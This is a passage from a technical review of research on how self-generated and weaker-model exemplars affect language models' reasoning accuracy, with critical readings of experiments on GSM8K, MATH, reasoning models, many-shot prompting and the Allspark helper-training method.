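In analogical prompting, the model writes an example and then answers with that example in its context. Either writing the example or having it in context could cause the gain. *Not the Example, but the Process* separates these two possible causes by comparing the integrated and decoupled prompts described earlier with a zero-shot prompt. The paper's illustration uses the problem of counting the ways to put 5 distinguishable balls into 3 distinguishable boxes. Each ball can go into any of the three boxes, so the answer is 3⁵, or 243.

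With the integrated prompt, the model wrote a problem with 4 balls and 2 boxes, gave 16 as its answer, and then answered 243 to the test question. The decoupled version takes two requests. In the first, the researchers requested only a similar problem and its answer, and the model again produced the one with 4 balls and 2 boxes. They then pasted this into a fresh prompt as an example, above the test question.

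All three prompts ask for final answers without working. The example therefore shows the solver that 4 balls and 2 boxes give 16, but not that the 16 comes from 2⁴. It gives much less information than the examples in most of the experiments above, which include the reasoning.

The researchers tested five models on GSM8K and on 5,000 MATH problems (accuracy in percent):

| Model | GSM8K: zero-shot | Integrated | Decoupled | MATH: zero-shot | Integrated | Decoupled |
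|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.8 | 57.9 | 49.1 | 33.3 | 39.4 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 54.6 | 50.5 | 33.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 36.0 | 41.2 | 36.5 | 34.4 | 38.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.7 | 35.2 | 33.6 | 25.3 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1 | 16.5 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 9.9 |

Integrated prompting scored highest in all ten comparisons, 2.5 to 9.1 points above zero-shot. On GSM8K, decoupled examples made almost no difference, which supports the paper's title. The MATH results support it less well, because decoupled examples raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 points, about two fifths of the 4.8-point gain from integrated prompting. For GPT-4.1, they added 4.2 points, two thirds of its gain from integrated prompting. Finished examples can evidently help even when they contain no reasoning.

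Adding more finished examples did not help Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K. It scored 33.6% with one, 31.9% with two and 32.4% with four. When it wrote the examples itself in an integrated prompt, its score rose from 35.2% with one example to 38.9% with two.

### What the writing adds

One possible explanation is that models write better examples in the integrated setting. To check this, the researchers put the examples GPT-4o had written during integrated prompting into decoupled prompts. GPT-4o scored 52.2% on GSM8K and 33.7% on MATH, each a point or two above its ordinary decoupled score but below the integrated one. The reused examples produced nearly half of the integrated gain over zero-shot on GSM8K, but less than a tenth of it on MATH.

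Another possibility is that writing anything before the answer helps. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote 50 random letters in place of a related problem, it scored 33.8% on GSM8K, compared with 32.7% zero-shot and 35.2% with a real problem. Writing random letters may therefore account for nearly half of the small gain from writing a real problem. Random letters also scored about the same as a finished example, leading by 0.2 points, or three questions out of 1,319.

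The strongest evidence against the paper's main claim comes from a control in which the solver copied out a finished example before answering. On MATH, copying raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% with decoupled prompting to 35.9%, compared with 37.9% for integrated prompting. Gemini-1.5-Flash rose from 36.3% to 37.8%, compared with 38.4%. Copying therefore closed roughly two thirds of the gap between decoupled and integrated prompting, even though the solver didn't create the example. The researchers conclude that the example's location contributes but that creating it is the main factor, yet their figures fit at least as well with location being the main factor.

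Location could matter because each token can draw only on what comes before it. In a decoupled prompt the example comes before the test question, so the model processes it without any information about the question. In an integrated response the example comes after the question, and copying puts it there too. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, provide evidence that such effects can be large. They gave models the whole prompt twice, which lets every part of the second copy draw on every part of the first. Without written reasoning, accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and it never fell significantly. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, with 5 significant gains, 1 loss and 22 ties.

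In a further test, the model also stated why it had created each problem, for instance to illustrate a tricky concept in geometry. This raised Llama-3.3-70B's GSM8K score from 35.2% to 45.5% with integrated prompts, where the model wrote the example on the spot, and from 33.6% to 41.6% with decoupled prompts, where it received a finished example. A finished example with a stated purpose therefore did 6.4 points better than an example written on the spot without one. Adding the purpose had a much larger effect here than changing how the example reached the solver. The stated purpose may have helped by hinting at a method that the question and answer alone do not reveal.

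The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the earlier text as it produces a new token. When producing the answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave more weight to the example under integrated prompting and more to the test question under decoupled prompting. The extra attention to the example appeared in the lower and upper layers, with little difference in the middle ones. The researchers interpret this as the model making better use of examples it has just created. But the example comes just before the answer under integrated prompting, while the test question does under decoupled prompting, so a general tendency to attend to nearby text would produce much the same pattern. The researchers did not measure attention when the model copied an example, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

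### When the model may show its working

Integrated prompting loses most of its advantage when the solver can write out its reasoning. On MATH, Gemini-1.5-Flash scored 78.2% zero-shot, 79.1% with integrated prompting and 78.7% with decoupled prompting. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.4%, 76.6% and 72.9% in the same three conditions. Integrated prompting improved on zero-shot by about one point for each model, whereas letting Gemini-1.5-Flash write out its reasoning raised its score by 44 points.

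Other experiments with written reasoning found no advantage for writing examples and solving the question in one response. Yasunaga and colleagues report comparable performance when they sampled the examples separately and put them in a new prompt, and they chose the single response for convenience. In *Relevant or Random* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024), one older model did much better with a separate prompt. Llama-2-70b-Chat scored 45.1% on GSM8K when it wrote five related problems and solved the test question in one response, and 56.2% when its examples were extracted and placed in a new prompt. The two runs may not have used exactly the same questions, but that is unlikely to explain an 11-point difference. GPT-3.5 did about equally well either way, at 71.5% and 71.2%. Llama-2 may have struggled to write five solved problems and then return to the original question.

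A weak model's examples are always decoupled, so the solver misses any benefit that comes from writing them. *Not the Example, but the Process* did not pair different models, so applying its results to such pairs is an extrapolation. If the results carry over, a solver that must answer without reasoning would start 1.6 to 8.9 points lower with a borrowed example than with one it writes itself. With reasoning, the gaps for the two models tested were 0.4 and 3.7 points. The copying test also suggests a simple remedy, which is to have the solver write out the borrowed example before it answers.

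### Relevant and irrelevant examples

Qin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether self-generated exemplars need to resemble the test question. They changed a few words of the analogical prompt so that GPT-3.5 wrote other kinds of problems. In one version they asked for problems "not applicable" to the question, and in others for random problems of the same type, of a different type, or from biology. A biology exemplar might explain how photosynthesis works. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, MATH and five reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

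| Exemplars written by GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the test question | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| "Not applicable" to it | 75.5 | 36.1 | 61.9 |
| Random, same type of problem | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, different type | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Random, biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

Relevant exemplars produced the lowest scores on mathematics but the highest on BIG-Bench Hard, where their average lead was only 1.3 points. The largest difference was on questions about sequences of events in time, where the score was 60.0% with relevant exemplars and 44.3% with random ones of a different type.

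Qin and colleagues left out a zero-shot baseline because Yasunaga and colleagues had already shown that analogical prompting beats it. That was a mistake, because the relevant exemplars may have done worse than none at all. Qin and colleagues' GSM8K score for analogical prompting was six points below the 77.8% in the original paper, and also below that paper's 75.8% for zero-shot reasoning. The figures are only roughly comparable, because OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 between the two experiments.

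The relevant exemplars also contained more mistakes. Qin and colleagues checked 50 self-generated MATH exemplars of each kind by hand and found correct solutions for 62% of the relevant ones, 72% of the "not applicable" ones and 86% of the random mathematics problems. A problem that resembles a hard question is usually hard as well, so the model is more likely to get it wrong. To test whether this mattered, they moved the exemplars into a fresh prompt and replaced their answers, either with random numbers or with answers from GPT-4, which were mostly correct. GPT-3.5's accuracy on MATH, in percent, was:

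| Exemplars | Answers as GPT-3.5 wrote them | Random numbers | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 37.0 | 36.0 | 44.4 |
| "Not applicable" | 39.8 | 38.0 | 41.2 |
| Random mathematics | 39.2 | 37.8 | 40.0 |

They conclude that the accuracy of the exemplars is the key factor, and that relevance is not. Their table doesn't fully support either claim. Most of the relevant exemplars already had correct answers, so if correctness were what mattered, replacing those answers with random numbers should have lowered the score sharply. It lowered the score by only one point, while using GPT-4's answers raised it by 7.4. Part of that gain may come from clearer or more complete solutions, since the answer part of these exemplars contains the worked solution as well as the final number.

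Relevance also seems to matter on MATH once the solutions are good. With GPT-4's answers, relevant exemplars scored 3.2 points higher on MATH than "not applicable" ones and 4.4 points higher than random ones, but all three kinds scored about 75% on GSM8K. This is probably because competition problems often depend on a particular method that a similar problem can demonstrate, while school arithmetic rarely does. Each run used 500 questions, so differences of a few points are only suggestive.

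This is discouraging for weak generators on hard mathematics, because the large gain came from a stronger model's answers, and a weaker model's exemplars would presumably be less accurate. The GSM8K results are more encouraging. Qin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write five random biology questions with answers, checked them by hand, and used the same five for every test question. GPT-3.5 scored 77.9%, its highest GSM8K score in their experiments. Facts about biology can't teach arithmetic, so any benefit must come from something more general, such as prompting the model to explain its answer fully. A much weaker model could write exemplars of that kind.

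Relevant exemplars also carry a risk. When an exemplar shares a lot of wording with the test question, models often copy its intermediate steps or even its conclusion, according to *From Harm to Help* (2025). Yasunaga and colleagues found a similar problem in eight of the 50 analogical prompting failures they examined, where the model had relied too heavily on a particular exemplar.

### Whether the examples need to be correct

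Several other experiments suggest that solvers can largely ignore mistakes in exemplars. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 lost less than one point when its exemplars explained wrong answers. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4 decodes shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, about as well after a demonstration full of errors as after a correct one. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), noise in the exemplars did little harm to Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and MATH in most settings.

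The best-known experiment of this kind is by Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They rewrote the reasoning in a standard set of exemplars by hand so that it no longer made sense, but kept the correct final answers. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and together they eat 35. The rewritten reasoning subtracts 32 from 42 instead of adding them, introduces an unexplained 6, and still ends with the correct answer, 39. With such exemplars, text-davinci-002 scored 39.5% on GSM8K, compared with 48.5% with valid reasoning and 15.4% with no reasoning in the exemplars. When the model reached the right answer after seeing the invalid exemplars, its own reasoning was usually sound.

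Invalid reasoning thus kept about three quarters of the benefit, but the nine-point loss is still substantial. Putting the parts of the reasoning in the wrong order did more damage, lowering accuracy to 23.1%, and replacing them with material unrelated to the exemplar's own question lowered it to 11.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning's relevance to the question it is supposed to answer matters more than its validity. This is compatible with the findings of Qin and colleagues, who varied whether the exemplar fits the test question. For example, a clear explanation of photosynthesis is relevant to an exemplar question about photosynthesis even if the test question is about something else.

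The strongest evidence that mistakes matter comes from Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* They gave GPT-3.5 three exemplars with correct answers and inserted extra steps into the reasoning. Some steps were true but irrelevant, such as a fact about the number of oceans inserted partway through a sum. Others were wrong, such as a base-10 addition in a base-9 calculation. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over light, medium and heavy noise.

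| Task | Clean reasoning | Irrelevant steps added | Wrong steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 46.4 | 32.1 | 13.1 |
| Base-11 addition | 23.9 | 14.5 | 8.1 |
| Turning commands into action sequences | 32.7 | 25.4 | 26.0 |
| The same, with longer sequences in the test | 9.2 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Working out family relationships | 45.7 | 42.7 | 32.8 |

Wrong steps lowered accuracy on base-9 addition by 33 points. Taking a majority vote over several answers barely helped, raising accuracy from 13.1% to 18.5%. Part of the harm came from the interruption itself, since even true remarks lowered accuracy by 14 points on the same task. On the action sequences, true remarks did as much harm as wrong steps.

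The results likely disagree in part because some solvers depend on the exemplars more than others. GPT-4 can decode a shift cipher and Qwen2.5-72B can do school mathematics without being shown how, so they lose little by ignoring a bad demonstration. Text-davinci-002 depends more on exemplars. It scored 22% on GSM8K without any and 43% with five in the tests by Yasunaga and colleagues, and invalid reasoning in the exemplars lowered its score by nine points in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Base-9 addition is rare in ordinary text, so GPT-3.5 probably had to get much of the procedure from the exemplars, and it copied their mistakes too. This explanation fits the results, but it remains a conjecture because the experiments used different models and different kinds of errors.

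The errors are also in different places. Random final numbers leave the steps intact, so a solver that imitates the steps can still work out its own answer. Zhou and colleagues instead corrupted the steps and kept the final answers correct. This kind of damage is harder to prevent when a weak model writes the exemplars, because the usual filter keeps any solution that reaches the right answer and would have kept all of their corrupted exemplars.

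Correctness may matter even less when models answer without any reasoning. In the zero-shot test in *Not the Example, but the Process*, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 7% of MATH questions correctly. It also had to answer the problems it invented without reasoning, so most of those answers were probably wrong unless the problems were much easier. Writing these examples still raised its score to 12.9%.

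The number of errors and whether they follow a pattern also matter. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, found that four or five wrong exemplars made little difference, whereas 40 cut accuracy by about half on two of their three tasks. On the third, a yes-or-no puzzle about coin flips, they reversed every answer in the exemplars, and with enough of these the model began to reverse its own answers. A weak model's errors could be random, which would give the solver no such rule to learn, but a small model that misreads every question of a certain type would produce a consistent error that the solver might learn.

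These results suggest that a weaker model's mistakes should do little harm on tasks the solver can already do, but its exemplars can add little there beyond a format. Exemplars could help much more on tasks where the solver needs to learn a method from them, but a wrong step also does the most harm on those tasks, and a weaker model is usually more likely to make one. The best case would be a small model that has mastered one narrow procedure, such as base-9 addition, and writes exemplars for a larger model that hasn't. None of these experiments tested such a pair.

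## How the solver's own ability limits what examples add

A weak model's examples can only help a solver that benefits from examples at all. Many recent models already reason step by step when asked, and on standard mathematics tests they often do no better with examples than without, whoever wrote them. If a strong solver scores the same with a weak model's examples as with a strong model's, it may be getting nothing from either.

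### A format effect can look like a reasoning gain

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* covers open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, plus Ministral-8B and two older models, Llama2-7B and Qwen-7B. The researchers ran the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt, including the zero-shot baseline, which had no exemplars, told the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer in a box so that it was easy to find.

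The grading method affected the scores more than the exemplars did. Common evaluation software for GSM8K takes the last number in a response as the answer. In one example in the paper, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the software extracted 12. The exemplars all end with "So the answer is" and a number, so a response that copies this ending is easier to grade correctly. Under the original grading, prompting with exemplars scored higher than zero-shot prompting. When the researchers graded the boxed number instead, the zero-shot score rose above all the others.

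In an invented example, a solver gets 90 of 100 problems right without exemplars, but follows 15 of those answers with a remark that contains another number. The grading software marks those 15 wrong, so the solver scores 75%. With exemplars, it drops the remarks, gets 89 problems right and scores 89%. The exemplars appear to add 14 points, although the solver got one fewer problem right.

The researchers also replaced parts of the exemplars with "xxx". Under the original grading, accuracy fell as they masked more, and with everything masked it returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level. Keeping only the phrase "So the answer is" still helped, even though it contains no mathematics. In this first round, they corrected the zero-shot score but not the exemplar scores, which exaggerates the zero-shot lead. They corrected both in the later comparisons.

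Some gains go beyond format. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a test of reasoning about clock and calendar time, scores the format and the answer separately. A Llama model that failed to produce usable answers zero-shot got 36.8% right with two exemplars and 42.2% with eight, and many of its remaining errors were in the correct format. Phi-4 improved from 41.0% with four exemplars to 46.4% with eight, while Mistral stayed at about 36%. Scoring can also make exemplars look worse than they are. In the runs through a commercial interface, 22 of 500 answers were missing with two exemplars and 88 with eight, and the researchers counted these as wrong. The additional missing answers alone could lower the eight-exemplar score by up to 13 points.

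### Which solvers still benefit

With the grading fixed, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tried seven ways of choosing eight exemplars from the training data. Recent models usually scored about the same as they did zero-shot, or lower. The occasional gains on GSM8K from using fewer exemplars were around 0.2 points.

Exemplars clearly improved the accuracy of Llama2-7B, Qwen-7B and the small Llama3.2-1B, even with format errors removed. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without exemplars, although it is much smaller than the older Llama2-7B and Qwen-7B. A solver's training therefore seems to matter more than its size. The researchers suggest that recent models have already seen many worked solutions in training, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

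Llama2-70b, which improved so much with Gemma-2b's exemplars in the earlier prompting results, comes from the same generation as Llama2-7B. A newer solver might have gained much less from the same exemplars.

The researchers gave Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters solutions by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. These solutions generally worked better than the standard exemplars but usually did not beat zero-shot prompting. One exception was the 72B model when it saw six solutions by Qwen2.5-Max on MATH. The 72B model also did about as well when the researchers replaced half the words in its exemplars with "XXX", which suggests that the ability of the model that wrote the exemplars hardly matters.

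Exemplars clearly affected Llama3.1-8B's reasoning on GSM8K, without making it better on average. The model got 183 questions wrong zero-shot and 182 wrong with eight exemplars, but only 91 of these were the same questions. With exemplars, it solved 92 questions it had previously missed and missed 91 it had previously solved, so the outcome changed on about 14% of the test. The researchers conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars, citing the low attention that Qwen2.5-7B gives them, but their own error counts are evidence against this.

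A solver's ability also limits how much exemplars can hurt it. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added distracting material to eight logic exemplars and shuffled their premises, leaving the reasoning and answers correct. On the hardest questions, accuracy dropped by 9.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. Stronger recent models scored within about 2% of what they scored with clean exemplars. A strong solver should therefore cope better with a weak model's clumsy writing, though this may not extend to wrong steps, which these exemplars didn't contain.

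### A few exemplars for reasoning models

The models discussed so far write out their reasoning mainly because the prompt asks for it. *Reasoning models*, such as DeepSeek-R1, have been trained further, usually with reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before every answer. Two sets of experiments on smaller models trained on R1's output led to opposite conclusions about whether exemplars help.

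*From Harm to Help* used R1's long solutions as exemplars, picking those closest to each test question. Adding one exemplar lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 6 to 16%, and adding three lowered it by as much as 35%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, three exemplars lowered accuracy by 4 to 8%. Two of the five solvers had trained on R1's solutions and still did worse with the exemplars, which counts against the idea that exemplars work best when they resemble text the solver saw in training.

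Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, instead found large gains from exemplars. With five exemplars, the 32B model trained on R1's output rose from 42.3% to 79.0% on MATH and from 10.0% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME. But the lower scores came from a zero-shot prompt that contained only the question and the word "Answer:". Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the MATH score to 75.6% without exemplars, which accounts for most of the gain. On GSM8K, the model scored higher with that sentence (92.0%) than with the exemplars (83.2%).

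The bare prompt also seems to have made several of these models malfunction. On the AIME questions, the 32B model averaged 414 remarks such as "Wait" per question, compared with 2.6 when it saw five exemplars. The 7B model scored only 6.7% zero-shot on the 2024 AIME, but 42.0% zero-shot on the 2025 AIME in *From Harm to Help*. The two exams probably don't differ enough in difficulty to explain that gap. Even with exemplars, the 7B model never scored above 23.3% in the tests by Ge and colleagues.

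The one R1-trained model based on Llama supports this explanation. It used a slightly different prompt template and scored 36.7% zero-shot on the 2024 AIME, far above the others. Adding five exemplars lowered that score to 23.3%, and also lowered its scores on three of the other five datasets. Exemplars can evidently help a reasoning model when the prompt is poor, but they often harm one that is already working properly.

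Ge and colleagues also recommend using a single exemplar. The 32B model scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME with one exemplar, 30.0% with three and 43.3% with five. The exam has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and they did not publish this comparison for any other dataset.

*From Harm to Help* proposes what may be a safer way for reasoning models to use exemplars. The solver compares the exemplar's question with the test question, notes which techniques should carry over, and then works from those notes without seeing the exemplar's solution. On the 2025 AIME, this raised the 7B model from 42.0% to 48.0% and GPT-4.1 from 34.0% to 48.0%. A vote over three ordinary answers gave the 7B model 46.7%, so much of its gain may come from the extra computation. The method could also keep a weak model's faulty steps out of the final reasoning, but the researchers tried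 it only with exemplars from strong sources.

### Up to 128 exemplars

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* tests whether longer prompts give a solver enough material to learn from, using 16 to 128 worked solutions, most of them taken from the datasets' own training material. On classification tasks, where each example is a text and a label, more examples helped steadily. On reasoning tasks, the scores of ordinary models such as Qwen2.5-14B were unstable and often fell as examples were added, and even Llama3.3-70B did worse. The larger reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, improved with more examples.

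The researchers describe a near-steady rise for the Qwen3 reasoning models as well. Their detailed results for Qwen3-14B and GPT-5.2 are less regular (accuracy in percent; DetectiveQA asks questions about detective novels):

| Solver | Task | 16 exemplars | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
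| Qwen3-14B | DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | DetectiveQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Only GPT-5.2 on DetectiveQA improves at every step. On geometry, Qwen3-14B's entire gain comes between 64 and 128 exemplars, and GPT-5.2 gains nothing. The results include no zero-shot baseline, so they measure the effect of adding exemplars to the first 16, but not whether using exemplars is better than using none. They therefore don't contradict the losses other researchers measured with one to three exemplars.

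To test whether the solvers were using the reasoning in the exemplars, the researchers kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. With 16 exemplars on geometry, Qwen3-8B scored 57.62% either way, while Qwen3-14B's score rose slightly, from 66.17% to 67.01%. With 128, both scores fell, from 67.01% to 65.76% for Qwen3-8B and from 73.07% to 70.56% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers take this as evidence that the models absorb procedures from the exemplars.

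Even the larger drop is small, though, at 12 of 479 problems. Going from 16 to 128 exemplars raised Qwen3-8B's score by 9.4 points with matching solutions and by 8.1 with mismatched ones, so most of its gain did not depend on reasoning that fitted the questions. For Qwen3-14B, the gain with mismatched solutions was about half as large as with matching ones. These models may learn something from large numbers of solutions, but much of the benefit comes from something else, perhaps from seeing many more questions with their answers.

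The choice and order of exemplars also matter. Choosing those most similar to the test question gave worse results on reasoning tasks than choosing the least similar. For example, the closest match to a geometry question about the altitude of a right triangle used the fixed proportions of a triangle with a 60-degree angle, a method that does not apply. This may partly explain why similar exemplars did so much harm in *From Harm to Help*. Rearranging the same 64 exemplars so that each led more smoothly to the next raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 75.4% to 80.8%. Many of the differences between generators in the earlier experiments are smaller than this gain.

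### Own solutions against a stronger model's

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* also compares exemplars from different sources. The researchers gave models their own solutions to the training questions as exemplars, in some cases keeping only those with wrong final answers. They also gave the weaker solvers solutions by a stronger 14B model. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over five random orders.

| Solver and task | Exemplars | From the dataset | By a stronger model | By the solver |
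|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, geometry | 16 | 23.6 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| | 32 | 22.2 | 34.3 | 35.9 |
| | 64 | 26.0 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| | 90 | 32.8 | 33.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 16 | 83.5 | 86.3 | 83.6 |
| | 32 | 85.2 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| | 64 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 91.1 |
| | 128 | 86.9 | 81.2 | 88.5 |

Llama3.1-8B's own exemplars appear to be the ones with wrong answers, since the figures match those the paper gives for that set. They still beat the dataset's correct solutions by 12 points with 16 exemplars. The stronger model's solutions did nearly as well, so for this solver, whether a language model wrote the exemplars mattered far more than which model wrote them. Format may again partly explain this, because a solver that imitates the dataset's terse solutions may skip steps or present its answer differently. Without a zero-shot score, we can't tell whether the model-written exemplars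 helped or the dataset's solutions did harm.

The paper's conclusion that self-generated exemplars consistently beat a stronger model's is too strong. Qwen3-8B scored two to three points higher with the stronger model's solutions at 16 and 32 exemplars. At 64 and 128, it did better with its own, and the stronger model's solutions lowered its score by up to seven points.

They also argue that the advantage of self-generated exemplars shrinks as the solver improves, because a stronger model can follow solutions written in an unfamiliar way. The ordinary models' results on geometry fit this claim. Qwen2.5-14B gained only 0.7 to 3.1 points when its own wrong solutions replaced the dataset's, while Llama3.1-8B gained 3.3 to 13.7. The reasoning models' results on number theory do not fit it, since Qwen3-14B gained 3.0 to 4.5 points from its own solutions and the weaker Qwen3-8B gained 0.2 to 3.0.

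All the transfers between models ran from strong to weak, so none directly tested whether Qwen3-8B's solutions would help Qwen3-14B. If the main obstacle is that a solver can't follow the exemplars, a weaker model's simpler solutions should cause a strong solver little trouble. But Qwen3-14B can presumably follow the dataset's solutions too, and it still did better with its own.

### How well weaker models can use stronger models' reasoning

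Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how easily one model can continue another's reasoning. They took correct solutions by 12 open reasoning models to problems from MATH, GPQA and the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They cut each solution off at successive points, three sentences apart, and had a much weaker model, Phi-3-Mini or Llama3.2-1B, carry on from there. The main score, *first-order transfer utility*, is the weak model's average accuracy over all these cut-off points:

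FOTU = (1/|X|) · Σₓ μ(x)

Here μ(x) is the weak models' accuracy after seeing the first x percent of the reasoning, and X is the set of percentages tested. A high score means the reasoning becomes useful early. Unlike an exemplar, the reasoning is about the test question itself, so the weak model may simply find the answer in it.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 sources, solving 81% of the problems, but it ranked eleventh for transfer. Its reasoning is fairly short and probably omits steps that a weak model needs. Longer reasoning generally transferred better, with a correlation of 0.68. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for transfer, followed by OpenReasoning-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were also more accurate than most of the other sources, each solving 70% of the problems. The correlation between transfer and the source's accuracy was −0.39, which is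 too weak to support a general rule that better solvers are harder to follow.

Kimi-K2-Thinking owed much of its lead to stating the answer early. When Roytburg and colleagues removed the portions that already contained the answer, the model fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. OpenReasoning-32B then came first on all three tests, although it solved only 58% of the problems itself. GPT-OSS-120B came last on MATH and GPQA. Wrong solutions also misled the weak models, lowering their average accuracy by 33 points. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) warns that reasoning that transfers well can also spread mistakes from one model to another.

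Missing steps may also help explain why GPT-3.5's explanations harmed Llama2-7B, though length alone clearly did not prevent the harm. Small models trained on long reasoning face a related difficulty.

The ranking of sources stayed much the same when Roytburg and colleagues used stronger recipients. On 151 MATH problems, the ranking for Llama3.3-70B correlated at 0.92 with the ranking for Phi-3-Mini. However, the choice of source made less difference for a capable recipient. Phi-3-Mini's scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.75 depending on the source, while those of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. Part of this narrowing is inevitable, because a model that solves most of the problems has little room to improve. Scores also depended on how closely the source resembled the recipient. Qwen2.5-14B outscored Phi-3-Mini on MATH by 0.33 with Qwen-based sources and by 0.24 with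 other sources.

Some of these later pairs match a weaker source with a stronger solver. Qwen3-4B was more accurate across the three tests than six of the 12 sources, including OpenReasoning-32B. Roytburg and colleagues do not report separately how much Qwen3-4B gained from those six.

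## Weak models trained to help a fixed strong solver

In most of the experiments so far, a weak model wrote as it normally would, and researchers then checked whether the text helped the solver. Several newer methods train the weak model directly to help, by rewarding it when a solver answers correctly after reading its text, whether or not the weak model could have answered the question itself. Teach-Back was a step in this direction, but it trained generators to imitate the solver's explanations, which is only a proxy for usefulness.

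Below, *helper* means a weak model trained this way. The solver's weights stay fixed, so one helper could serve many solvers, including those available only through a commercial interface.

### How Allspark trains a helper

Allspark, in which two models take turns within one line of reasoning, does not use the strong model during training at all. Liang and colleagues start with two copies of the same small model. One is the helper, and the other plays the part of the solver. In their experiments with Qwen3 models, training works as follows:

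1. The solver copy reads a problem and writes up to 128 tokens of reasoning.
2. The helper reads this and continues for up to 256 tokens.
3. The two alternate, each reading everything written so far, until one of them ends the reasoning or they reach a shared limit.
4. The solver copy writes the final answer, and a program marks it right or wrong.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the helper's segments more likely if the answer scored above the average of 32 attempts at the same problem, and less likely if it scored below. The solver copy never changes.

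After training, a stronger model replaces the frozen copy. The formal objective is:

max_π J(π) = E[R(x, y)], with ρ fixed

Here π is the helper, ρ is the solver, x is the problem and y is the final answer. R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value of a single helper segment z, written after the reasoning h, is:

Q(h, z) = E[R(x, y) | h, z]

A segment's value is the probability that the two models will reach the right final answer if they continue from the end of that segment. Suppose they would succeed in four of ten continuations after one segment and seven of ten after another. The segments' values are then 0.4 and 0.7, so training favours the second, even if the first contains more correct arithmetic.

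One of the paper's examples asks for the area of an octagon whose corners divide each side of a 27 cm square into thirds. The strong solver alone answered 526.5. In the shared reasoning, the helper remarked that cutting off the square's corners produces the octagon. The solver then subtracted four triangles of 40.5 from 729 and got the correct answer, 567. The helper did none of the calculation. (It may not have mattered much either, since the solver had just been wondering about triangles with 9 cm legs.)

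A segment's value depends on which model continues from it, and in training that model is always the small copy. A reminder that keeps a small model from failing may be useless to a large one that would have succeeded without it. The objective also allows the helper to become a better solver and write out the whole solution. Liang and colleagues do not report how well the trained helper solves problems alone, which would have shown whether this happened.

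### Which of the Qwen results survive sampling error

The helper was Qwen3-1.7B, and the strong solver was Qwen3-4B. For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained a copy of the 1.7B model in the ordinary way, rewarding it for solving problems by itself, and used it as a helper. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the number of correct answers out of 128 in brackets.

| Helper for Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | Logical reasoning |
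|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 (124) | 81.2 (104) |
| Untrained | 93.0 (119) | 79.7 (102) |
| Trained to solve problems alone | 89.8 (115) | 79.6 (102) |
| Trained with Allspark | 96.1 (123) | 82.8 (106) |

The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 128 questions, that is 1.5 points for a score of 96.9% and 3.5 points for 81.2%. The Allspark helper's gain of 1.6 points in reasoning could therefore easily be due to chance.

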